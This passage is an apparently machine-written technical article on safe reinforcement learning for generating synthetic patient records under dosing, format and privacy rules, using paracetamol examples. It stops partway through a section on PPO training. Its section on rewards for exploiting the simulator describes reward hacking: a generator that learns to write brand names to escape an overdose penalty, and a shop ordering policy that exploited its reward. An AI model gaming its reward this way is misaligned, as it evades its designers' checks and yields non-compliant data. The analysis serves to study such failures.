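# Safe reinforcement learning for generating clinical data under compliance and dosing constraints

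## How reinforcement learning generates clinical data, and what compliance requires

Synthetic patient records are generated by a computer program to resemble the records of real patients without describing any real person. Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a program. The program makes choices, receives a numerical score for the result and learns to favour choices that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program must stay within while improving its score. For clinical data, these limits cover, among other things, how much of a drug a patient may receive, how a trial must lay out its data and what a record may reveal about the people in the training data. It is fairly easy to write such limits into a program but harder to get compliant records out of it, because a series of permitted steps can still add up to a record that breaks a rule.

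### Why researchers make synthetic records

*Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) uses the US Food and Drug Administration's definition of synthetic data, which should represent the structure, properties and relationships of actual patient data but contain no real information about individuals. The paper distinguishes process-driven methods, which run equations that describe the body, such as how fast it clears a drug, from data-driven methods, which train a statistical model on real records and draw new ones from it. Many trial reports use "synthetic control arm" for a comparison group of real patients from earlier trials or hospital files, a usage that Pasculli and colleagues consider mistaken.

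The most common reason for generating synthetic clinical data is to share it. Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Health Gym* that researchers often have to set up formal collaborations and sign data use agreements before they can get hospital data. A synthetic copy that nobody can trace back to a patient could be shared freely. Their collection offers synthetic versions of three cohorts: 3,910 patients with acute hypotension, 2,164 with sepsis and 8,916 people with HIV.

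A second motive is the small size of many medical datasets. A trained generator can produce any number of records, but the extra ones contain only what the model learned about patients from the original data. Small datasets also make the generator hard to train, which is why Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation*. The leading methods often use hundreds of thousands of data points, while one of their two test datasets, on diabetes, covers 1,067 patients.

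Programmers also need synthetic data to test software. They must write the code that turns raw clinical trial data into tables for regulators at the start of a trial, when it has few or no patients. *Virtual Data, Real Standards* (Shabadi, Patil and Henshaw, 2026) simulates a whole trial to test this code, using random sampling and hand-written rules rather than reinforcement learning.

### Generators and dosing policies

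Reinforcement learning can train a generator, which produces records, or a dosing policy, which chooses a treatment based on a patient's condition. The safety literature deals far more with dosing policies, so it matters which of the two a result concerns.

*The Health Gym* generates synthetic records with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces records and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Reinforcement learning is used only afterwards, when other researchers train dosing policies on the synthetic data. *MedGym* (2026), by Wang, Kawano and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning in the generation itself. It builds simulated patients from intensive-care records and trains a dosing policy by having it treat them. The trained policy can then treat further simulated patients to produce new datasets, which makes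 it part of the generator.

Dosing policies and data generators differ in what their rewards measure. Designers usually reward a dosing policy when patients get better, but they reward a generator when its records look real, and real records contain a good deal of mediocre care. A generator that uses an excellent dosing policy produces histories of patients who received unusually good care, which may be the wrong data for studying what hospitals do.

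### One generated hospital stay

The sepsis data in *The Health Gym* cover stays of 8 to 80 hours in four-hour windows. Here is an invented stay in the same format, with only two measurements. Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, and a vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure.

| Hours | State (part of it) | Action for the next four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | arterial pressure 58 mmHg, lactate 4.2 mmol/L | 1,000 ml of fluid, no vasopressor |
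| 4 | pressure 62, lactate 3.6 | 500 ml of fluid, low-dose vasopressor |
| 8 | pressure 70, lactate 2.3 | no fluid, same vasopressor dose |
| 12 | pressure 75, lactate 1.6 | no fluid, no vasopressor |

The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment, and the *action* is the treatment. The *policy* is the rule that links them, usually expressed as probabilities. For example, at a pressure of 62 after a litre of fluid, the policy might give a 70% chance of starting a vasopressor. The *reward* is a number attached to each step or to the end of the stay. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists severity scores as typical short-term rewards and survival as a typical long-term reward. The whole sequence, from first state to last action, is a *trajectory*.

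A Markov decision process describes this set-up mathematically. It assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so whoever defines the state has to include any relevant history. For example, the row for hour 8 does not show that the patient has already had 1.5 litres of fluid, so the state has to include that total if a rule or the patient's body depends on it.

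### Two ways to set up generation

One approach generates a record as text, field by field. *DISCO-TAB* (Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues, 2026) turns each row of a table into a string of clauses such as "Gender is Male" and trains the language model GPT-2 to continue it. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), not a medical decision. When the record is complete, four discriminators score it between 0 and 1: one scores single tokens, one single clauses, one pairs of fields that correlate strongly in the real data, and one the whole row. A weighted sum of these scores gives a single reward, which is scaled up for records with rare diagnoses.

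Espinosa-Dice and colleagues shorten the procedure to one step. Their generator, RLSyn, sets a probability distribution for every field, draws all the fields at once, and receives a reward from a discriminator. *SynRL* (2024), which adjusts a generator of clinical trial records, also makes one record per episode. With a single step, a rule has no sequence of decisions to govern, and a limit on total cost is the same as a limit on the one action.

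The other approach simulates care. *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (Chan, Bica and colleagues, 2021) writes the probability of a patient history as a product of two parts. The environment gives the probability of the next measurements, given everything so far, and the policy gives the probability of the clinician's next action. The parts are separate, so a user can change the clinician's policy without changing the patient model. The package doesn't include rewards, but a user can define one, train a policy on it by reinforcement learning and use that policy to generate data.

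*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) gives a small example. Each simulated patient has ten features scaled between 0 and 1. Starting values come from normal distributions, such as one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15 for blood pressure. A cautious policy picks one of five treatments, for example favouring a glucose-lowering drug when glucose is high. A transition rule then adds the treatment's effect, some interactions and a little noise. Very low oxygen ends the trajectory early. Repeating this process produced 10,000 trajectories of up to 50 steps.

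Fixed time steps can hide the timing of doses. Wang and colleagues object that a model with a uniform step cannot distinguish a treatment's effect over two hours from its effect over six. Their simulator takes elapsed time as an input alongside the state and the treatment. Timing matters at least as much as the dose for a rule about the interval between doses.

### The constrained Markov decision process

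The standard way to add limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives every step a cost as well as a reward. Over a trajectory of H steps the problem reads:

**maximise over π: E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d**

- π is the policy, the thing that training adjusts.
- t counts the steps from 1 to H, and Σₜ adds up over them.
- sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t.
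- r is the reward function and c the cost function. Each returns a number for a state and an action, and c is never negative.
- E is the expected value, the average over all trajectories that the policy could produce, given the starting patients and the way states change.
- d is the limit on the expected total cost.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form, with κ for the limit. The problem predates today's neural networks. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* maximises the expected total of one reward function under inequality limits on others. When there are several rules, each has its own cost function and limit.

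Suppose the cost c is 1 for every dose above a maximum and 0 otherwise. Setting the limit d to 0.01 then permits an average of one excessive dose per hundred trajectories, or about a hundred in a dataset of 10,000 trajectories. Only d = 0 forbids them entirely. Many papers, including *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), also discount later costs, multiplying by a further factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, an overdose at the fiftieth step counts about 0.61 times as much as one at the first. This suits dosing poorly, because a late overdose does no less harm than an early one.

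*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every time step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a chance constraint that caps the probability that a trajectory ever enters an unsafe state. If no record may contain a violation, a hard constraint is needed, and an algorithm designed to satisfy constraints on average may not enforce it.

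### Four kinds of rule

*Format* rules govern how a record looks. The main standard for clinical trials is the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), the layout in which sponsors submit trial data to regulators. It sorts data into domains such as demographics, exposure (the doses given) and adverse events, with prescribed variable names and terms. Shabadi and colleagues checked, among other things, whether every record in their simulated data belonged to a valid subject and visit. A date in the wrong notation breaks a format rule even if the patient's data are otherwise sensible.

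*Clinical plausibility* rules concern whether such a patient could exist. Ilaty and colleagues mention language models that assign pregnancy diagnoses to male patients. Even real data can contain impossible numbers. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues threw out days on which a wearable device recorded more than 20 kilocalories burned per minute.

There are at least five kinds of dosing rules, and they differ in how much of the record must be read to check them. The limits below are for an invented drug.

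| Dosing rule | Example | What a check has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose | at most 100 mg | the dose |
| Interval | at least 6 hours between doses | the time of the previous dose |
| Cumulative dose | at most 300 mg in any 24 hours | every dose in the past 24 hours |
| Contraindication | no dose in severe kidney failure | the patient's condition |
| Rate of change | at most 25 mg more than the last dose | the previous dose |

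Privacy rules protect the people in the training data. Kuo and colleagues test for membership disclosure, where someone can map a synthetic record directly to a real one, and attribute disclosure, where someone who knows part of a person's data can recover the rest. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assess a related risk by measuring the distance from each real record to the nearest synthetic one. If training records lie closer to synthetic records than real records left out of training do, an attacker can guess who was in the training set.

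Unlike the other three kinds of rule, a privacy rule can be checked only by comparing the record with the training data. A perfectly formatted and medically sound record may still be an exact copy of a real patient's.

### Restricting states, actions and rewards

Restrictions on *states* mostly bound individual values. The ten-feature simulator clamps each feature to between 0 and 1 after every step, and RLSyn squeezes its continuous values into the same range. These bounds still allow combinations of values that no living patient shows.

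Restricting *actions* means removing options before the policy chooses, usually with an action mask that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. For example, if a policy gives 50 mg a probability of 50%, 100 mg 30% and 200 mg 20%, a mask with a 100 mg limit removes the last option and rescales the others to 62.5% and 37.5%. This is simple when an action is a dose. In a generator that writes text, the dose may spread over several tokens with the unit last, so the mask has to track which field the generator is writing and what the digits so far could become. An advantage of writing field by field is that the mask can use earlier fields to restrict later ones, such as ruling out a pregnancy once the text contains "Gender is Male". If a generator draws all fields at once, the designer has to reject or repair inconsistent records afterwards.

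Ilaty and colleagues do not use fixed rules even for format. They train a discriminator to recognise malformed values, arguing that fixed decoding rules are brittle and that a discriminator adapts to different tables without anyone writing rules for each. The drawback is that the generator is rewarded for producing valid diagnosis codes but not required to produce them.

Restricting *rewards* means lowering the reward for records that contain violations, but the penalty for a single violation can be small. *DISCO-TAB* averages the clause scores over a record so that no single violation dominates. In a record with 13 fields, one clause whose score drops from 1 to 0 lowers that average by 1/13. The average is one of four equally weighted parts of the reward, so the total falls by about 2% of its maximum if the other three discriminators' scores don't change. Those discriminators may have to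 detect contradictions between clauses, because the clause discriminator reads one clause at a time, and "Gender is Male" and "Pregnancy is Yes" are each unremarkable alone.

Under any fixed penalty, a large enough gain in realism makes up for a violation. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on violations instead of choosing in advance how much realism offsets one. *MedGym* uses elements of both approaches for sepsis. Its reward penalizes vasopressor use, and the benchmark tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety.

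### Errors and depicted violations

Suppose a record shows a 400 mg dose of the invented drug, four times the maximum. The dose is an error if the designers asked for a routine course of treatment, but correct if they asked for an overdose. In an overdose record, they still need to check that the other entries fit: an adverse event at a believable time, some response from the staff, and an entry for the protocol deviation. A team testing an overdose alarm needs records that accurately describe this kind of mistake in care.

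Shabadi and colleagues assign every simulated subject a "journey", such as full completion, withdrawal after an adverse event, or death during the study, before the program writes any clinical data. The exposure module is then designed to produce dose reductions, skipped doses and interrupted infusions, which the adverse-event module uses. They also mix pounds and kilograms in the raw data because real sites do so and the software must handle both. They concede that simulated data cannot fully capture the protocol deviations of real trials.

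A mask that deletes every dose above the limit would make this worse, because it removes intentional overdoses along with errors. The designer needs to label each record's intended scenario before generation, so that the dosing limits apply to routine records and a different check applies to planned exceptions. The label also lets the designer exclude planned overdoses from the error rate. If 150 of 10,000 records contain an excessive dose and 120 of those were planned, the error rate is 0.3%, not 1.5%.

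Generators trained on hospital data usually have no such label. Hospital records contain real overdoses as well as typing errors that look like overdoses, and a discriminator that rewards resemblance to those records will reward both.

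## Theory: why permitted steps can add up to a non-compliant record

Many dosing rules cover a period of time, so checking a single step means also checking earlier steps, and sometimes later ones. For example, Zentiva's *Paracetamol 500mg Tablets (P)* (2025), an official UK product label for a common painkiller, allows people over 16 to take two 500 mg tablets every four hours, up to eight tablets (4 g) and four doses in any 24 hours.

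Suppose a generator writes one medication entry every four hours, and an action mask limits each entry to 0, 500 or 1,000 mg. The label allows each of these as a single adult dose.

### Six permitted doses

Six entries cover 24 hours, so if the generator writes 1,000 mg in each, the patient receives 6 g without the mask blocking any of them. Zentiva warns that 5 g or more may damage the liver in people with risk factors, such as regularly drinking too much alcohol, and that 10 g or more may do so in any adult.

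The obvious repair is a counter. The state now includes the total for the current date, and the mask blocks any dose that would push that total above 4 g. The following doses still get through:

| Time | Dose | Total for the date | Total for the past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | 1,000 mg | 1 g | 1 g |
| Monday 16:00 | 1,000 mg | 2 g | 2 g |
| Monday 20:00 | 1,000 mg | 3 g | 3 g |
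| Tuesday 00:00 | 1,000 mg | 1 g | 4 g |
| Tuesday 04:00 | 1,000 mg | 2 g | 5 g |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 1,000 mg | 3 g | 6 g |

Neither date has more than 3 g, yet all six doses fall within 24 hours. The counter resets at midnight, but the label's limit applies to any 24-hour period.

A rolling total fixes this. The state stores the last five entries, and the mask adds them to the proposed dose. After four doses of 1,000 mg, the mask allows only 0 mg until the oldest dose drops out of the window. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) generalizes this to rules that cover a window of w steps. Adding the previous w − 1 actions to the state turns such a rule into a hard limit on the next action.

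Including earlier doses makes the state larger. Three possible doses in five earlier slots make 3⁵ = 243 histories, and with hourly entries there would be 3²³, or about 94 billion. A program can easily store 23 numbers, but a learning algorithm has to work out good behaviour for all those histories. This may be more manageable than it sounds. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* studies a problem in which the program knows the rule and has to learn only the rewards. For some kinds of rule, the difficulty of learning then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the window.

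Storing only the amount left, such as "1 g", is enough to check the next dose but not to work out the following total. Of two patients with 1 g left, one may regain another gram of allowance in four hours and the other only in twelve.

### Facts that the state leaves out

A rolling total covers only the doses that the program counts. Suppose the patient also takes a cold remedy with 500 mg of paracetamol per sachet, and the record lists it by brand name under home medicines. Eight tablets and four sachets contain 6 g of paracetamol, but the program counts only the 4 g from the tablets. According to the label, patients should not combine the tablets with any other product that contains paracetamol. To enforce this, the program needs a list of every product's ingredients and must check it before adding up the doses.

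Doses taken before the record begins cause the same error. If a patient took 3 g at home on the morning of admission, a counter that starts at zero permits another 4 g by the next morning.

A dosing policy at the bedside may be unable to find out whether a patient is taking the sachets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) handles hidden facts by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with what the program has observed so far. That would rule out the tablets for any patient who might be taking the sachets. A generator has an advantage here because it generates the whole patient record, so its designer can have it write the home medicines first and then treat them as known. This requires training data that mention such medicines, and a hospital's files may not cover what people buy at a pharmacy.

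### Written rules and intended rules

The label allows at most 4 g and at most four doses in 24 hours. Six entries of 500 mg total only 3 g but still break the dose limit. Of the 729 ways to fill six slots with 0, 500 or 1,000 mg, 78 exceed 4 g and 256 contain more than four doses, so a check that counts only grams passes 178 non-compliant days. The dose count is the more useful rule because four doses of at most 1,000 mg can never exceed 4 g.

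A programmer could miss other restrictions on the label. Patients should not take the tablets for more than three days without consulting a doctor. Children aged 10 to 15 may have one tablet up to four times a day, or 2 g in total, so a mask with the adult limit would permit a 12-year-old twice that amount. For severe kidney or liver impairment, the label advises "care" but gives no number. A program can't check for that, so someone has to translate the word into a dose or an interval, or send such records to a clinician.

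Rules also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods for fixing their constraints at design time and assuming they stay valid. A mask built from a drug label needs to be reviewed whenever the manufacturer revises the label.

### Limits on an average

The standard constrained Markov decision process limits an expected cost. Suppose the cost is the grams of paracetamol taken in 24 hours and the limit is 4 g. A generator that writes 3.5 g in 95% of trajectories and 6 g in the other 5% has an average of 3.625 g, so it satisfies the constraint even though 500 of every 10,000 records show an overdose.

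Much worse mixtures also pass. If 80% of trajectories contain 4.5 g and the rest contain no paracetamol, the average is 3.6 g. Tightening the limit is a poor remedy, since even an average of 2 g allows 44% of trajectories to reach 4.5 g. It would be better to limit the share of trajectories above 4 g directly, instead of the average dose.

The same problem arises outside medicine. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-aware autonomous retail coordination in artificial intelligence cities*, note that a shop must stay within its purchasing budget and warehouse space in every period. They therefore correct each order before it goes out instead of using a method that limits violations on average.

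### Small risks over many steps

Suppose the mask processes one dose in a thousand incorrectly, perhaps because some entries use grams and others milligrams. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step trajectory is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Reducing the share of affected trajectories to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

The share of trajectories containing an error depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If all the errors fall in the same few trajectories, the share can be as low as 0.1%. It cannot exceed 10%, because 100 steps at 0.1% each add up to 10%. A violation rate per step therefore does not determine how many records a user would have to throw away.

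The problem gets worse in longer records. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for a fixed number of steps and notes that the guaranteed probability can fall quickly as that number grows.

Designers sometimes deliberately accept a small risk at each step. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four steps. At each step, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The specification allows a total risk of 10% over the four steps. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still meet that limit by acting as safely as possible from then on.

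At the first step B passes this test, because the agent could choose A three times afterwards. If nothing bad happens, B passes at each later step for the same reason. An agent that chooses B every time ends in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the policy breaks the specification even though the shield approved every step. A shield could instead count risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields hard to compute and also conservative, since they block actions because of risks the agent has already survived.

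### Steps with no permitted action

Suppose an invented trial protocol also requires at least 500 mg at 08:00, before a procedure. A patient receives 1,000 mg at 12:00, 16:00, 20:00 and 00:00, and nothing at 04:00. Although every entry so far has obeyed both the protocol and the label, no compliant entry is possible at 08:00, because the protocol requires a dose and the label forbids one.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the *safe set*, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the *feasible set*, the states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. After the midnight dose, the patient is in the safe set but no longer in the feasible set.

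Könighofer and colleagues describe how a designer can find such states in advance by working backwards. The designer starts from the states that break a rule, marks every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. In the example, the 08:00 dose is possible only if the previous five slots contain at most three doses. A patient who has had three by 20:00 must therefore get nothing at 00:00 or 04:00, so the mask has to block a midnight dose even though neither rule forbids it by itself.

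If the designer skips this work, the program needs a way to continue when no action is permitted. A simple mask has none, because it divides the probability of each permitted action by their total, which is now zero. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that shields can also lead an agent into a state with no permitted action, even when it perceives its surroundings perfectly. *ProSh* (2025) uses the action with the lowest estimated risk instead, which keeps the program running but may break the rule.

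Unlike a clinician, a generator can discard the record and start again. But the finished dataset would then contain too few patients who needed frequent pain relief, because they would run into the conflict most often.

### Rewards for exploiting the simulator

Reinforcement learning optimises the score the designer defined, including any mistakes in it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a hand-written reward may overlook details and so reward unsafe behaviour. For example, if every dose of paracetamol in a simulator lowers pain and never harms the liver, and the reward depends on pain alone, the best policy always gives the largest available dose. A rolling limit holds the policy to 4 g a day, but it can still write 4 g a day for three weeks unless the designer has also coded the three-day rule.

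Penalties can fail in a similar way. Suppose the penalty for an overdose applies only to entries that contain the word "paracetamol". Writing a brand name instead avoids the penalty without changing the patient's treatment. Training can produce this substitution without any intent to cheat, because it makes higher-scoring records more likely.

Syed and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a simulated shop with 500 products, where the ordering policy exploited the reward in a category that spoils quickly. They corrected it with rules for that category, which they could write only after noticing the failure.

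### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The generator never chooses an action that the mask forbids in the current state | The mask reads the state correctly and leaves at least one action |
| Lagrangian method | Average costs meet their limits in the long run | Some policy meets every limit with room to spare; the algorithm finds the best policy for each penalty and keeps adjusting the penalties |
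| Shield | No violation at all or, for probabilistic shields, a risk that the agent could still keep below a threshold after each action | The shield's model covers everything relevant to safety; the start is safe; a safe action exists |
| Projection | The output satisfies the constraints in the projection and differs as little as possible from the proposal | A permitted output exists, and "as little as possible" has a clear meaning |

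These guarantees don't depend on whether an action is a real dose or an entry in a synthetic record. The experiments behind them come mostly from other fields, such as games, robotics and driving.

A mask usually acts on the scores that a neural network gives to actions before turning them into probabilities. The common technique, described in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), replaces a forbidden action's score with a large negative number so that its probability becomes practically zero. Masking at this point does not bias training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that without a mask, training that discourages invalid actions in some states can affect the rest of the network and make valid actions rarer in other states. For example, punishing 1,000 mg as a fifth dose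 might make it rarer as a first dose, where it is normal. The mask's guarantee covers only what is on its list, and researchers have measured violations in simulators that offer only permitted actions.

The Lagrangian guarantee is easier to misread. A Lagrangian method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the penalty λ after each period of training or use:

**λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − d))**

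Here Cₖ is the average cost in period k, d is the limit and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the running average of the cost then meets the limit with probability one. The theorem covers the whole sequence of changing policies, so the guarantee doesn't extend to stopping at some point and keeping the latest policy.

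In a paracetamol example without the 500 mg option, each 1,000 mg dose adds one point of realism, and the average is limited to four doses in 24 hours. If the penalty per dose, λ, is below 1, each dose still raises the score and the best policy writes six, whereas above 1 it writes none. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, so a compliant policy has no advantage. λ therefore moves up and down around 1, and the generator switches between patients on 6 g and patients on nothing. Once two thirds of the trajectories contain 6 g, the average is 4 g, so the theorem holds even though those records show an overdose.

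Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a different example, in which an agent has to divide its time among three places and no fixed set of weights ensures that it does. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on electricity demand, only 7 of the 414 combinations of fixed penalties used in training met both requirements.

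The theorem requires that some policy meet every limit with room to spare. No policy can do this when the limit is zero overdoses, because it would have to produce fewer than zero. The theorem therefore does not cover hard constraints such as a ban on overdoses, and a designer who wants its guarantee has to set a limit that allows some.

Training can fail when a constraint is impossible to satisfy. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a simulated arena was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The penalty kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed. When the experimenters instead imposed a full set of achievable constraints, the agent satisfied them all but failed completely at its main task, until they added success at that task as another constraint. A generator could similarly learn to comply by never prescribing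 the drug.

A single penalty also applies equally to all patients. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a rule meant to hold in every state would in theory need a separate penalty for each state. If overdoses occur only in a small group, such as patients with liver disease, they hardly affect the average and the penalty stays low. Lagrangian training has left violations in tests on simulated patients.

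Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee always depends on its model of the world. If the model misclassifies a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Strict shields guard against every outcome possible under the model, however unlikely, so they may block many actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a compromise for a driving simulator, which used a cautious model that matched reality most of the time and needed fine-tuning for each application.

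How much this matters depends on the rule. Adding up the doses gives the total dose but not the effect on the liver. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) separates these two kinds of check for policies that choose interventions. Its budget check covers one step ahead, needs no simulation, and replaces any proposal that would exceed the budget with no intervention. Its glucose check needs a model to predict several steps ahead.

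The budget check would work just as well in a generator, but the glucose check's guarantee would mean something different. A generator's patient exists only in the simulator, so a shield that uses the simulator's equations can predict the patient's glucose perfectly. The record will then satisfy the glucose rule, but real patients might not respond to treatment that way.

Projection changes a forbidden output as little as possible. If the last five entries contain 3.5 g and the generator proposes another 1,000 mg, projection onto the 4 g limit gives 500 mg. Adding the four-dose limit reduces this to 0 mg, because 3.5 g already takes at least four doses. The nearest permitted dose is easy to find because doses are measured in milligrams, but for a choice between drugs, there may be no sensible measure of which alternative is nearest. Krasowski and colleagues raise this difficulty for discrete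 actions in general.

They also point out that projection moves forbidden actions to the edge of the permitted range, where they accumulate. This is tolerable in a dosing policy, but in synthetic data it would produce a suspicious number of patients on exactly 4 g, which an analyst might mistake for a prescribing habit. Projecting generated states, such as laboratory values, carries the same risk.

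### Turning a budget into step limits

A 24-hour limit is a budget, and there are several ways to enforce it at each step. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and gives a trajectory an infinite penalty once the budget falls below zero. Steps can use up the budget but never restore it, so once it falls below zero it stays there, and checking it at every step is equivalent to checking it at the end. If a compliant policy exists, the best policy for this altered problem stays within budget with probability one. In practice, *Sauté RL* uses a large finite penalty because an algorithm cannot train on an infinite one, so a large enough reward can again outweigh an overdose.

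Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained policy alone and filters its actions. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

**step limit = remaining budget / remaining steps**

He also adds a tiny constant to the divisor and tightens the limit when conditions look risky. Without those refinements, a generator that always writes the largest available dose of paracetamol would proceed like this:

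| Step | Budget left | Step limit | Dose written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 mg | 667 mg | 500 mg |
| 2 | 3,500 mg | 700 mg | 500 mg |
| 3 | 3,000 mg | 750 mg | 500 mg |
| 4 | 2,500 mg | 833 mg | 500 mg |
| 5 | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| 6 | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |

The total is exactly 4 g, but the patient has had six doses, so the record still breaks the four-dose rule. The method also blocks 1,000 mg at the first step, although that is the normal adult dose.

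Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within its step limit if the program accurately estimates how much of the budget each action uses and there is always an alternative that uses little enough. His theorem about the total also requires that the step limits add up to no more than the budget. In the table they add up to 4,950 mg, which exceeds the 4 g budget, so the theorem doesn't apply. With exact counting, the total still cannot exceed 4 g, because no step limit is ever larger than the budget left.

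The budget shield in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) lacks this property because it doesn't block actions that use up budget until the budget has run out. With 500 mg left, it would allow a dose of 1,000 mg, bringing the total to 4.5 g. The paper therefore measures how often the system stays within budget and does not claim that the shield ensures it.

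Even exact step limits reproduce the calendar-day error if the budget resets every six steps. Suppose a patient has nothing at 12:00 and 16:00, then 1,000 mg at 20:00, 00:00, 04:00 and 08:00. The step limits permit all of this. The budget then resets at 12:00, which allows 500 mg at 12:00 and another 500 mg at 16:00, for a total of 5 g within 24 hours.

So far Tomashevskiy has tested the shield only in driving simulators. It cut the average collision rate across four tasks from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but only from 0.0254 to 0.0198 when cars merged in the most changeable traffic. The shield limits a measure of closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, which only approximates the risk of a crash. A dose can be measured more exactly, in milligrams, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would enforce a dose limit.

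### When restricting the steps is enough

Restricting each step does guarantee a compliant record if four conditions hold:

- The rules are complete. For paracetamol that means the number of doses, other products, the patient's age and the length of treatment as well as the total.
- The state carries all the history that the rules refer to, including doses from before the record begins.
- The check is exact. It may refuse some permitted actions without endangering compliance, but it must never pass a forbidden one.
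- A permitted action is always available, which means that no permitted action may lead to a state without one.

The proof begins with the record's first state, which complies with the rules and has a permitted action. The check ensures that the chosen action leads to another compliant state, and the last condition ensures that this state also has a permitted action. The same argument applies at each step until the record ends. Krasowski and colleagues use this reasoning for masking, projection and replacement, but also require the model of the environment to cover everything that could happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to environments whose behaviour is partly unknown. A shield is non-blocking if it always permits at least one action, and the paper proves that a policy that has followed such a shield so far can always continue to follow it.

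The label's numerical limits on paracetamol can meet these conditions. Writing 0 mg is always permitted under them, because dropping the oldest entry and adding a zero cannot increase the total or the number of doses. The trial protocol requires a morning dose, so 0 mg is not always permitted, and the designer again has to work backwards to find which earlier doses to block.

Experiments support the theory where researchers know the system well. Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, projection and replacement on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all three methods stayed safe. A medication chart is in some ways easier, since the generator writes every dose and the program only has to add them up. Laboratory values are much harder. Nobody can list every combination a patient might show, so the rules for them remain incomplete however carefully the program checks each step.

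## Experiments with reinforcement-learning generators of patient records

Researchers who train generators by reinforcement learning have mostly rewarded records that look real or that help with a particular analysis, and then measured how realistic, useful and private the records are. They have mostly not checked each step against explicit rules, and they rarely report rule violations.

### A reward for looking real

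In RLSyn, the one-step generator from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, the state is 128 random numbers and contains no clinical information. A neural network turns these numbers into a mean and a variance for each continuous feature and a probability for each yes-or-no feature. The action is the complete record sampled from these distributions. A separate output of the same network predicts the record's reward.

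The reward comes from the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a record is real. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a policy in small, limited steps. One round goes like this:

1. The generator draws a batch of records and notes how probable each one was.
2. The discriminator gives each record a score between 0 and 1, which is its reward.
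3. The program subtracts the reward that the generator predicted. The difference is the *advantage*, which is positive if the record did better than expected. The program then rescales the advantages so that they average 0 across the batch, with a standard deviation of 1.
4. The generator changes its settings to make records with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It does this two or three times with the same batch.
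5. The discriminator trains for three to five steps on a mixture of real records and new synthetic ones, so that its scores keep up with the generator.

PPO limits the change in step 4 by maximising the average of this quantity:

**min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )**

Here Â is the advantage, and ρ is the record's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. RLSyn uses ε = 0.1.

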